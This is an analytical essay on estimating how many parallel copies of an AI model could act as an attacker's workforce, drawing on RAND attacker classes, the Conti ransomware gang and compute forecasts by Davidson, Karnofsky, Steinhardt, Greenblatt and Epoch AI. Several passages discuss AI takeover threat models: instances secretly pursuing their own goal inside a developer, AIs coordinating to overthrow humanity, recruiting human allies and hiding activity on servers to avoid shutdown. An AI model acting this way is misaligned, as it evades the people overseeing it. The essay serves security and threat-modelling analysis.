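# Parallel instances and inference compute as an AI actor's workforce

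## How a running AI model differs from a team of people

Once a developer has trained an AI model, many copies of it can run at the same time. Chat services depend on this to let thousands of people hold separate conversations with the same model at once. Researchers who study AI-enabled attacks view the simultaneous copies as a workforce, and computing power determines its size. This changes what an AI actor could carry out. An "AI actor" is an attacker that relies on running AI models for its labour, whether people set its aim or the AI system has come to pursue one of its own.

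### What a threat model assumes about people

Security specialists describe attackers in a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, sorted hacking operations against AI companies into five classes. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which come down to people, skill, time and money:

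| Class of operation | People | Skill | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Some limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional, opportunistic | 1 | Broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agency, routine | 100 | Experience across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
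| Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND calls the single scale a simplification, since real attackers vary separately in funding, expertise and workforce size. The simplification is reasonable for human attackers, because an organisation that can pay a thousand specialists for years will usually have the other resources too. Headcount is also fixed in each row for the length of the operation, because it takes time to recruit people, train them and come to trust them.

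Recruiting is the quickest of these. Krebs on Security (2022), a cybercrime news site, reviewed almost two years of leaked internal chats from Conti, a gang that broke into organisations and extorted ransoms from them. Conti had a human resources department that constantly interviewed candidates. In May 2021 its boss wanted 100 more programmers by the end of the summer holidays. A manager counted 62 staff on 18 July and 87 on the payroll on 30 July. If the two figures count the same thing, that is fast growth, so "fixed headcount" is only an approximation. But most of the staff were junior coders and testers who earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, and they kept leaving because the work was monotonous and the pay was low. The leaders also fired many employees several times as a precaution after a security breach.

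Training skilled people takes much longer. According to *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, it takes from one year to nearly three to train and certify an "interactive on-net operator", a role that US Cyber Command considers critical. Officials put the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 per person, and some Army officers left the service soon after they qualified. A state can still have a large cyber workforce, but training time, cost and departures keep its size from changing quickly. A later GAO review counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in the Defense Department's cyberspace operations, plus more than 9,500 contractors. In 2022 the Army planned to roughly double its cyber forces over five years.

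A team of people also has to be vetted and supervised. An average Top Secret clearance in the United States takes 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people who hold such clearances, and the decision takes longer than the investigation that precedes it. Governments can speed this up. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that high-risk background investigations fell from 157 days to 60 (for the fastest 90% of cases), and about four in five workers can start after a preliminary check. Illegal groups have no vetting office, and supervising members puts them in danger. In *The terrorist's dilemma*, Shapiro asks whether the tools that covert groups use to monitor and discipline their members create weaknesses that governments can exploit. Conti's experience suggests that they can, since its managers ran the gang by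 chat and outsiders learned about its payroll from the chat logs.

### What an instance is

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. All instances of a model have the same weights, and therefore the same abilities, but each has its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier steps it is working from. One instance may have the layout of a bank's network in its context, while another has a half-finished tax form.

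Operators normally load a model's weights once onto a group of chips, which then work on many contexts at the same time, so a new instance does not usually need its own copy of the weights. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, works through the numbers for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The model's trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes, and the rack has room for more than 25 times that. On Epoch AI's figures, the rack could process a 6,000-word briefing for each of some 870 new instances in about a second.

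That second replaces the hiring, and the briefing replaces the induction course. A new instance doesn't need the one to three years of training, because the developer has already paid to train the model and every instance inherits the result. Starting on an empty rack takes longer, as someone has to move the weights there first. The operator can end an instance just as easily by closing the session, which frees the memory for another. Often no person is involved. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, describes sessions of AI agents (instances that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) launching several short-lived sub-agents, each with a fresh context.

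Running a model also takes far less computing than training it. Models read and write in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. For each token, a running model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for every weight it uses. Training does the same and then works backwards through the model to adjust the weights, which brings the total to about three times as much computing per token, and it does this for trillions of tokens. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, a later session that handles a million tokens, or some 750,000 words, takes about one thirty-millionth of the computing that the training took.

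The 2022 Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* compares an AI model to Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. The essay concludes that whoever had enough computing power to train a model has enough to run a very large number of copies once training is over. Computing power used to run a trained model, rather than to train it, is called inference compute.

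### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

A model writes its output in order, and each new token depends on the ones before it. An instance's serial speed, the number of tokens it produces per second, determines how fast it can work through a chain of dependent steps. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as roughly the minimum that users find acceptable, and in spot checks in May 2026 it found leading models running at 30 to 60. At 35 tokens per second, an instance writes a 500-word page in about 19 seconds.

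The throughput of a set of chips is the total number of tokens per second that it produces across all instances. Batch size is the number of instances that the set serves at the same moment. The three quantities are tied together:

**throughput = number of instances × serial speed**

Epoch AI estimates that the 72-chip rack has a throughput of about 400,000 tokens per second on fairly short requests, based on a calculation fitted to measured runs. At 35 tokens per second per instance, the rack can serve around 11,000 instances, or far fewer if each has to hold a long context in memory.

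The identity always holds, but it does not make throughput a constant. Here are invented round numbers for one set of chips:

| Instances at once (batch size) | Serial speed (tokens per second) | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 |
| 2,500 | 40 | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 100,000 |

At small batch sizes, the chips spend most of their time fetching the weights from memory. One fetch serves every instance in the batch, so extra instances add a lot of output and slow the others only moderately. At the larger batch sizes further down the table, the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, so going from 2,500 instances to 5,000 adds no total output and halves the speed of each instance.

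The best row for an attacker depends on the job. If a plan needs 720,000 tokens of reasoning in which every step builds on the last, one instance from the top row finishes in an hour and one from the bottom row takes ten. Adding the bottom row's other 4,999 instances does not shorten that time. If the job is to look through 5,000 unrelated files, the two bottom rows take the same time and the top row takes five times as long.

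An instance is not equivalent to a worker in the ordinary sense. The identity counts only instances that are producing tokens, so it leaves out an agent that is waiting for a program to finish. It also does not give the number of tokens that correspond to a day of human work, which varies a great deal from task to task.

Chips differ too, so analysts convert them to a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, and a chip with twice the computing power counts as two. Epoch AI uses the unit to estimate the capacity of five leading AI developers. However, the number of instances that one H100-equivalent can run is not fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An old conversion rate will therefore tend to underestimate how many instances a given amount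 of computing power can run today.

### Available and directed workforce

Counting chips gives the available workforce, meaning all the instances those chips could run. An attack depends on the directed workforce, the instances actually working towards the AI actor's own aim, which can be far smaller. Suppose a company's chips could run 100,000 instances. On an ordinary day, 60,000 answer customers, 30,000 write code for the staff, and there is room for 10,000 more. If 200 of the instances writing code are secretly pursuing some other goal, the available workforce is 100,000 and the directed workforce is 200. The gap is smaller for a criminal who rents a model. Money and account limits determine how many instances the criminal can run, and some of those may refuse the work.

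Epoch AI's estimates of developers' computing capacity can overstate how many copies of a model a developer could run, because they combine the capacity used for research, training and running models. Chips that are training a new model can't run copies of the old one unless someone interrupts the training.

The Cold Takes essay assumes for the sake of argument that people keep building AI systems that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity. Under that assumption, nearly every copy in the world belongs to the directed workforce. The essay says so explicitly and treats the likelihood of such coordination as a separate question. Readers who use its headcount in a threat model without the assumption are making a much stronger claim than the arithmetic supports.

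### How a copy differs from a hired person

Conti gave its employees five-day weeks and staggered them so that somebody was always on duty. Testers had to recheck the gang's malware about every four hours because Microsoft updated its antivirus software that often. Instances need no shifts, and one that runs without pause at 35 tokens per second writes about 3 million tokens a day. Epoch AI's figures for the price of Kimi K2.6 and for how much an agent reads per token it writes imply a cost of around $36 a day, or about $1,100 a month, which is in the range of what Conti paid most of its staff. The big saving is in not having to find the thousandth worker or keep it for more than an hour, and not obviously in wages. At that price, the syndicate's $1 million in RAND's table would pay for 1,000 instances, the headcount of the top class, for nearly four weeks, but not for that class's skill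 or infrastructure.

Copies of a model compare least favourably with a human team on skill. Conti had separate departments for coders, testers, administrators, reverse engineers (who take finished software apart to find its weaknesses) and the hackers who broke into networks. A manager whose team lacks one of these skills can hire someone who has it. Instances of a single model all have the same abilities, so if the model is poor at reverse engineering, ten thousand copies will be too. Their attempts may still differ, because their contexts differ and model output is usually somewhat random, but those attempts vary around the same level of skill.

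Instances of the same model also share weaknesses. A false document that deceives one instance will probably deceive most of the others. Defenders who learn to recognise one instance's habits also learn something about the rest. Human staff more often make independent mistakes, so a sceptical colleague may catch what the others have missed.

Copies also run on someone's servers, and an instance stops when its server does. Human criminals depend on servers too, but less completely. Conti repeatedly lost control of machines it had infected because nobody had paid the bill for a server or a domain name, but it still had its staff. Cold Takes argues that people could not count on switching off an AI's servers, because a large population of AI systems could recruit human allies to rent others, or could hide its activity on a company's own servers. That may be right for a large and capable population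 that is already coordinating, but the argument is weaker for the first few hundred instances, which would have to arrange all this before anyone noticed.

### Kinds of evidence

Estimates of the potential size and value of such a workforce rest on evidence of quite different quality. The oldest estimates are calculated from the computing power needed for training. They give an order of magnitude, and any error in their assumptions carries through to the result. Measurements of chips sold and tokens served are firmer, but they describe the available workforce and provide little information about the directed one. Engineering models, such as Epoch AI's account of the rack, relate batch size to serial speed, and researchers can check them against real hardware. The numbers of copies in scenarios about the future show what informed people find plausible, but they are not independent data.

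Researchers test the value of extra copies in controlled experiments by giving the same task to one instance and to many, then comparing the results. These tasks have clear answers, unlike most real operations. Observed cases of agent teams and AI-run attacks are closer to real operations, but they are few and skewed towards attackers who were caught.

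## Calculating the number of copies from training compute and the brain

The first forecasters to count AI workers did not know how many chips developers owned or how many tokens they served. They could estimate how much computing a developer had used to train a model, and how much one copy would need to run. Division then gives a headcount:

**copies = available compute ÷ compute per human-equivalent worker**

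A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a given task in a day as one person. Forecasters measure the computation of both the AI and the human brain in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one multiplication or addition. The notation 3e25 means a 3 followed by 25 zeros.

### From a training run to a stock of chips

Developers rarely publish how many chips they have, but outsiders can estimate the compute used to train a well-known model. The same chips can run the model once training ends. *What will GPT-2030 look like* (Steinhardt, 2023) points out that training compute therefore sets a lower bound on the number of copies the developer can run.

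The true number could be well above that bound. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4's training had used about 0.01% of the world's computing resources, and that a developer with strong reasons could buy enough hardware to run ten times as many copies. Rival developers would bid for the same chips, which limits any one company's share but has less effect on the number of copies in the world, since whoever buys the chips will use them to run AI. A developer that normally splits its computing equally between training and serving customers could also double its workforce by pausing training.

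Since then, training runs have become a worse guide to how many chips a company has. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, its 2025 flagship, than to train GPT-4.5. An estimate of OpenAI's chip stock based on the newer run would wrongly suggest that the stock had shrunk.

### Davidson's calculation for GPT-4

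Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, worked out the best-known example in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Training GPT-4 took about 3e25 FLOP. Over 115 days, or 9.9 million seconds, that is about 3e18 FLOP per second.
2. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, a developer gets the most from a training budget by using about 20 tokens of text per weight. A budget of 3e25 FLOP then implies a model with about 5e11 weights, or 500 billion.
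3. At 2 FLOP per weight, each token the model writes costs 1e12 FLOP.
4. Dividing 3e18 by 1e12 gives 3 million tokens per second.
5. If one worker produces 10 tokens per second, the chips can run 300,000 copies.

Retellings of Davidson's calculation sometimes start from 2e25 FLOP, or use 2 FLOP in the second step instead of the standard 6. The first error gives about 250,000 copies and the second about 170,000. Neither matches Davidson's result, but both errors are small compared with the other uncertainties.

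The number of weights appears in both the training cost and the running cost, and it cancels. What remains is:

**copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time in seconds × tokens per second per worker)**

With 10 trillion training tokens, this again gives 300,000 copies. A bigger model therefore does not reduce the number of copies if the developer trains it on proportionally more text. Davidson assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times the weights and ten times the training data of the last. Training would then take a hundred times as much compute, and running the model would take ten times as much per token, so the training chips could run ten times as many copies with each generation, reaching 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. OpenAI did not follow that schedule, as its smaller GPT-5 training run shows.

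The calculation overestimates the number of copies by assuming that chips do as much arithmetic per second when generating text as when training, although memory access often slows them during generation. Another simplification may make the estimate too low. Industry analysts believe that GPT-4 has about 1.76 trillion weights and uses perhaps a tenth of them for each token, which would cut the compute per token to about a third of Davidson's figure and raise the number of copies to roughly 860,000.

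### What counts as one worker

Davidson's choice of 10 tokens per second matters more than either of those. He meant it as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. In an interview he gave the rate as 10 words per second, which is a third more tokens. Other forecasters have used the speed of typing, reading or inner speech. The table applies each of these rates to the same 3 million tokens per second.

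| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Copies of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 2.6 million |
| Reading | 238 | 5.3 | 570,000 |
| Inner speech, as fragments | 380 | 8.4 | 355,000 |
| Davidson's allowance, in words | 600 | 13.3 | 225,000 |
| Inner speech, expanded into full sentences | 4,200 | 93 | 32,000 |

Steinhardt takes both figures for inner speech from the same psychological research. People think in flashes of words, and the count rises about tenfold if those flashes are expanded into full sentences. He settles on 380 words per minute because it is close to reading and listening speeds. The choice is sensible, but it does not show that a model's token is worth as much as a fragment of human thought. Language models are wordy, which makes each token worth less. But they also write code and arguments with references at full speed, while people produce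 these far more slowly than inner speech.

The other common anchor is the brain rather than words. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. An H100 chip can do roughly 1e15 FLOP per second at full use, so this anchor gives about one worker per chip.

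A copy of GPT-4 that produces 10 tokens per second uses 1e13 FLOP per second, a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. The chips that could run 300,000 of these copies could run only 3,000 systems that each use as much computing as a brain. GPT-4 could not do most professional jobs unaided, so Davidson's 300,000 is better understood as the number of text streams the chips could produce at human pace. The brain figure isn't a measurement of any AI system either, and good software might do the same work with much less computing than neurons use, though the first software to do it might need much more.

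### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, used the brain approach in 2022 to estimate the workforce available on the day someone builds a human-level AI. He started from a report by Ajeya Cotra that forecasts AI progress from the computing power of biological brains, and he assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. In a footnote, he calculates that if training takes 1e30 FLOP and running one copy takes 1e14 FLOP per second, the compute used for training could run one copy for 1e16 seconds, or about 300 million years. He expresses this as several hundred million copies running for a year each.

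Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure for that input alone lowers the result to about 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions taken together would give a larger number than his, because they also imply a later training run that uses much more compute.

The 300 million years is a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the developer's chips took to train the model. If training took 100 days, the same chips would do that work in another 100 days, with more than a billion copies running at once. If training took two years, about 160 million would run at once.

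Steinhardt considers Karnofsky's count rather high. His own estimate starts from GPT-3, whose training compute could run the model for about 3,400 years at human thinking speed. He expected a 2030 model to use about 33,000 times as much training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the ratio of training compute to running compute grows with the square root of training compute, so it would increase about 180-fold. He multiplied by another four because OpenAI had made GPT-3 too large for its training compute. After adjusting for the shortage of new text to train on, he arrived at 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

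Steinhardt's 2030 model uses 1e28 FLOP in training, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure. With a training run as large as Karnofsky's, Steinhardt's method gives about 18 million copies, still about 17 times fewer than Karnofsky's estimate. This remaining gap comes entirely from the compute needed to run each copy. Steinhardt's figures imply nearly 2e15 FLOP per second, while Karnofsky uses 1e14. Neither had a human-level system whose compute use they could measure.

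Some forecasters then multiply their counts. A copy can work around the clock, which justifies a factor of three or four over someone who works eight hours a day. Davidson has also suggested a factor of two for better motivation and ten for faster thinking. However, dividing total tokens per second by a human rate already accounts for speed, so applying the tenfold factor to that count would include speed twice.

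### How the methods compare

The estimates differ most in how the compute needed to run a model changes as models grow. The next table keeps everything else nearly constant. In its scenario, a developer in 2030 has just spent 100 days on a training run of 1.9e29 FLOP, close to the 2e29 that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* says will likely be feasible by the end of the decade. The last column is for an AI that needs a hundred times as much compute as a person's output rate suggests, because it makes more mistakes or takes longer routes to an answer.

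| Assumption about running cost | 13.3 tokens per second per worker | 1.2 tokens per second per worker | 13.3 tokens per second, 100 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training compute, from GPT-3 | 7,800 | 90,000 | 78 |
| Rises with the square root of training compute (Chinchilla rule) | 21 million | 240 million | 210,000 |
| Follows from chip speed: 102 million H100-equivalents and a model 100 times GPT-4's size | 20 million | 225 million | 200,000 |
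| Equals the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second | 22 million | 22 million | 220,000 |
| Stays at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion | 70 billion | 61 million |

The top row is the least plausible because it would require developers to put all their extra computing into larger models and none into more training text. If they did, the number of copies would be the same for any training budget.

The bottom row starts from a rough estimate that ChatGPT was serving 9 million tokens per second in 2024, and scales that up with training compute. It assumes that the cost per token stays flat because it had done so before. By 2024, OpenAI was charging less for GPT-4 than it had charged for GPT-3 at its release. Six more years of growth at a constant cost per token produces more workers than the world's 5 billion people of working age, so a small error in the trend would change the number of workers enormously.

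Three rows give about 20 million in the first column, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The square-root row and the chip row both assume a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-4, so they share their most uncertain input. The chip row also assumes that future chips will use as small a share of their arithmetic capacity as the H100 did when it ran GPT-4. Better memory could roughly triple that row's figure. The brain row is calculated separately, but nobody knows whether human-level software will need as much computing as that row assumes.

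### Why output could grow faster than the headcount

All of these methods give twice as many copies for twice the chips. Epoch AI argues that a developer with twice the chips can get more than twice the output, because it trains the model once and every copy benefits.

The argument combines two assumptions. If the model stays the same, twice the inference compute produces twice the output. A developer can also hold output constant while it trades one kind of computing for the other, so that multiplying training compute by ten cuts the inference compute it needs by a factor of 10^c. Together these imply:

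**output ∝ inference compute × (training compute)^c**

Epoch AI's earlier work puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a developer uses 1e26 FLOP for training and 1e26 for running the model. Doubling the inference compute doubles the number of copies and the total output. If the developer also doubles the training compute, each unit of inference compute becomes twice as productive, so total output quadruples for twice the total compute. With c at 0.5, output would rise about 2.8-fold.

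Epoch AI says that in practice this trade works over only a few orders of magnitude, and that more training eventually stops bringing meaningful improvement on any given task. Its model also assumes that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, which it lists as an unrealistic simplification because many jobs do not divide neatly among more workers.

The extra gain goes to whoever trains the model. An attacker who steals a model's weights or rents access to it cannot change how much compute went into training it, so doubling the attacker's chips at most doubles the output.

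### The first human-level systems may be scarce

The main objection to the large headcounts comes from the same tradeoff between training and running a model. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason at length before they answer. If a model must write a hundred times as many tokens to reach human-level performance, the same chips support a hundredth as many workers.

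Ord (2025) concludes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in the compute used to run each deployed model would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* agrees that each copy would need more compute and that developers could run fewer copies at once. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies this point to Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, using the cost of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as its example. o3 had to process about 170 times as many tokens to raise its score on a set of visual puzzles from 75.7% to 87.5%.

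The objection has more force if long reasoning accounts for most recent progress, as Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. But MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the returns to longer reasoning diminish and that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens. A weak model therefore can't reason its way to human level however long it runs, and the first system to reach that level will probably need strong training as well. This makes multipliers in the thousands less likely, though it doesn't rule out multipliers of ten or a hundred.

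Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on the objection at the end of 2024. Greenblatt (2024), in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, works from money instead of FLOP:

1. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples each year, a leading developer will have about $15 million worth of computing an hour after three years.
2. A top human expert costs $300 an hour, so the same money would pay for 50,000 experts at a time.
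3. Suppose the first AI systems that match such experts cost ten times as much as they do. The developer can then run 5,000.
4. Each works about four hours for every hour that a person works, which makes 20,000 human equivalents.

This figure is about a thousand times lower than those in the middle rows of the table. Most of its inputs are ordinary business quantities, except the tenfold cost in the third step, which Greenblatt assumes for illustration. A cost a hundred times that of a human expert would give 2,000 human equivalents, and an equal cost would give 200,000.

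For attackers with little money, the price of AI work matters more than the number of copies. If expert-level AI work costs ten times the human rate, an hour costs $3,000. The $1 million budget of a crime syndicate in RAND's classification would then pay for about 330 hours, roughly what one person works in two months. At that price, only an actor with access to a large developer's chips would have an AI workforce.

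Greenblatt doubts that this scarcity would last. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini, a small model, roughly a year and a half after GPT-4. It was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps as capable overall, an improvement of about 20-fold a year. He admits that he picked a striking case, but he expects AI systems to speed up the research that makes them cheaper. At 20-fold a year, his 20,000 human equivalents would become 400,000 after one year and 8 million after two. At 50-fold, they would reach a million after one year.

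In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt suggests that scarcity might last three months or less. His published growth rates are too slow for that. Even 50-fold growth a year is only about 2.7-fold in three months, which would bring the workforce to around 53,000. Scarcity could end much sooner only if AI systems accelerated research far beyond the pace he used for the main estimate and had enough chips for their experiments.

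Even a short period with only a few thousand expert-level workers could change what an AI actor does first. It may do better to run less capable copies that use less compute on most tasks, and save compute-intensive reasoning for the steps that need it. A count of human equivalents leaves out systems well above human level. Greenblatt also argues that the same developer will be able to run a small number of them by the time expert-level work is plentiful.

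### Conclusions that survive a change of assumptions

The biggest state hacking operation in RAND's classification has 1,000 people. Fourteen of the fifteen figures in the table of methods exceed that, as does Greenblatt's estimate of 20,000. If a developer trains a human-level system by 2030 at roughly the projected scale, it will very probably be able to run more workers than the largest human team in current threat models. That conclusion holds despite tenfold errors in most of the inputs. The claim that AI workers would outnumber the human workforce is less robust, because it assumes that the compute needed to run each worker stays flat while total compute grows several thousandfold.

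The same figures are much less useful for judging how dangerous an actor with fewer chips would be. Someone who controlled 1% of the developer's computing would have about 200,000 workers under the Chinchilla rule, 2,000 if each task took a hundred times the computing, and 200 on Greenblatt's assumptions. A workforce of 200,000 would be larger than any intelligence agency's, while one of 200 would be somewhere between a crime syndicate and a top state operation. To choose between these estimates, an analyst needs to know how much computing a real system uses to finish a real task, which can't be worked out from a training budget or the brain.

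## Estimating digital workers from chips and tokens in use

By 2025, forecasters had enough data to make estimates without starting from a training budget or the brain. Press reports indicated roughly how much computing power OpenAI was renting, and ChatGPT's daily message counts were public. METR, a research organisation that compares AI models with people on timed tasks, had tested GPT-5 on software jobs of known length. In October 2025, Epoch AI combined this information to estimate that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

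A digital worker here is the same as a human-equivalent worker, and the estimate is a single division:

**workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens per human working day**

Epoch AI estimated each of the two inputs in two ways.

### OpenAI's tokens per day

One route to the number of tokens starts from chips:

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used roughly 44% of it to run models. That makes about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference.
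2. At their rated speed these chips could do about 8e25 FLOP a day. Chips that run language models reach only 5% to 30% of that speed, on Epoch AI's assumption, which leaves around 1e25.
3. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 billion and 300 billion weights for each token. At 2 FLOP per weight, a token costs 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP.
4. Division gives roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

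The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year before, so Epoch AI projected 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion.

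The routes share almost no inputs, so their agreement makes a hundredfold error unlikely. It is only weak evidence against a threefold error, because the chip route's estimates span a factor of ten and the message route assumes 4,000 tokens per message. If the average message used 1,000, that route's total would be 5 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also compares its result with the 980 trillion tokens Google's models processed a month in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day. This check is loose because Google's totals very likely include the tokens its models read, and models usually read several times as much as they write.

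### From tokens to workers

The simpler conversion uses the speed of human thought. At 380 words per minute, the rate Steinhardt also chose, a person produces about 240,000 tokens of thought in an eight-hour day. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would equal the output of 80 million people if a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

METR's tests don't rely on that assumption. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour working day of such tasks would take about 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

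| Conversion | Tokens per working day | Workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The software rows come closest to counting what a real system used to finish a real job, which the older methods didn't do. Epoch AI also kept the thinking-speed conversion because the exchange rate between tokens and human work varies so much with the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. The combined median of 7 million is close to the middle of the software range, so the thinking-speed figure seems to have raised the top of the interval more than it moved the median.

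An instance writing 35 tokens per second produces 3 million tokens a day, or roughly the work of 0.4 to 4 people under the software conversion. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 6 million such instances busy. The number of instances is close to the number of workers by coincidence, and the similarity would disappear if speed or token use changed.

### Why the count covers only some tasks

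The estimate covers only tasks that the model can finish, because there is no way to count the tokens needed for the others. Epoch AI points out that people can do many things that AI systems could not do in 2025 with any amount of inference compute, and for those tasks the number of digital workers was zero. The figure of 7 million means that OpenAI's chips could complete as many hour-long jobs of the kind GPT-5 could do as 7 million people would. It should not be read as 7 million programmers, still less as 7 million hackers.

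Multiplying by eight also treats a day's work as eight separate one-hour jobs. The steps of an intrusion or software project depend on each other over days, and an agent uses tokens to reread its notes and correct earlier mistakes. The number of tokens needed per useful hour may well rise with the length of the project. But the range of tasks that models can do has widened a great deal since GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

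GPT-5 is cheap to use for tasks it can do. At $10 per million tokens written, an hour-long software task cost $1 to $10, while an engineer would charge $50 to $100. At that rate, the $1 million that RAND allots to a crime syndicate would buy between 100,000 and 1 million hours, or 50 to 500 years of full-time work. At Greenblatt's illustrative price for the first expert-level systems, the same money would buy only 330 hours. The two prices apply to different work, so an attacker could have routine steps done in bulk and still be unable to afford the few that need an expert.

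Epoch AI also compares its result with the brain-based method. At Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP per second for each worker, 1e25 FLOP a day supports only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. Part of the gap arises because the brain-based workers run 24 hours a day. Counting each as three workers on eight-hour shifts reduces the ratio to between 20 and 25. The rest arises because GPT-5, at 35 tokens per second, uses 50 to 300 times less computing than the brain-based figure. GPT-5 could also do much less than a person, so the comparison can't show which method will suit a system that matches people at all kinds of work.

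### The world's capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled all the Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. There were 3.4 million of them in 48,000 racks, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that all of them serve Kimi K2.6 and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Kind of use | World output (tokens per second) | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
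|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General questions | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | Typical request from a coding agent | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | Long coding session | 500 million | 14 million |

Long contexts require more arithmetic and memory traffic per token, which here cuts output by a factor of 40. Context length is therefore the most important number to report with an estimate of the world's capacity.

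Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design as K2.6. Before the fit, the theoretical speeds were on average five times the measured ones, though the gap was smaller at high throughput. The fit lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to the 400,000 used earlier. The largest measured run used much less hardware than a full rack, so the rack and world figures are extrapolations.

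Demand is harder to estimate. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, including those that models only read. Blackwell chips alone could serve that load in short or medium contexts. Epoch AI also extrapolates from heavy users. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as staff at those companies, models would have to write between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second for them. The upper end is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply in long contexts.

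Meta's figure also gives a rough idea of how much AI labour an office worker uses. It comes to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day, assuming the models read 25 tokens for each one they write. Under the software conversion, that is equivalent to between 0.125 and 1.25 workers.

Epoch AI found that supply for a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand around tenfold, and it concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents with long contexts. The demand figure is weaker because it counts tokens from small and large models alike, and a company that moves simple questions to a smaller model can serve many more tokens without more chips. But Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours, which was a sign of strain. A shortage would raise prices for an attacker who rents computing power. It would also make a large hidden workforce inside a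 developer harder to overlook, because it would take capacity from customers or researchers who were waiting for it.

### One rack

A single rack is a better unit for most threat models than the world's stock of chips, because a criminal group or a small state might obtain one. A rack of 72 GB200 chips equals about 180 H100s and draws about 150 kilowatts, by the conversion rates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

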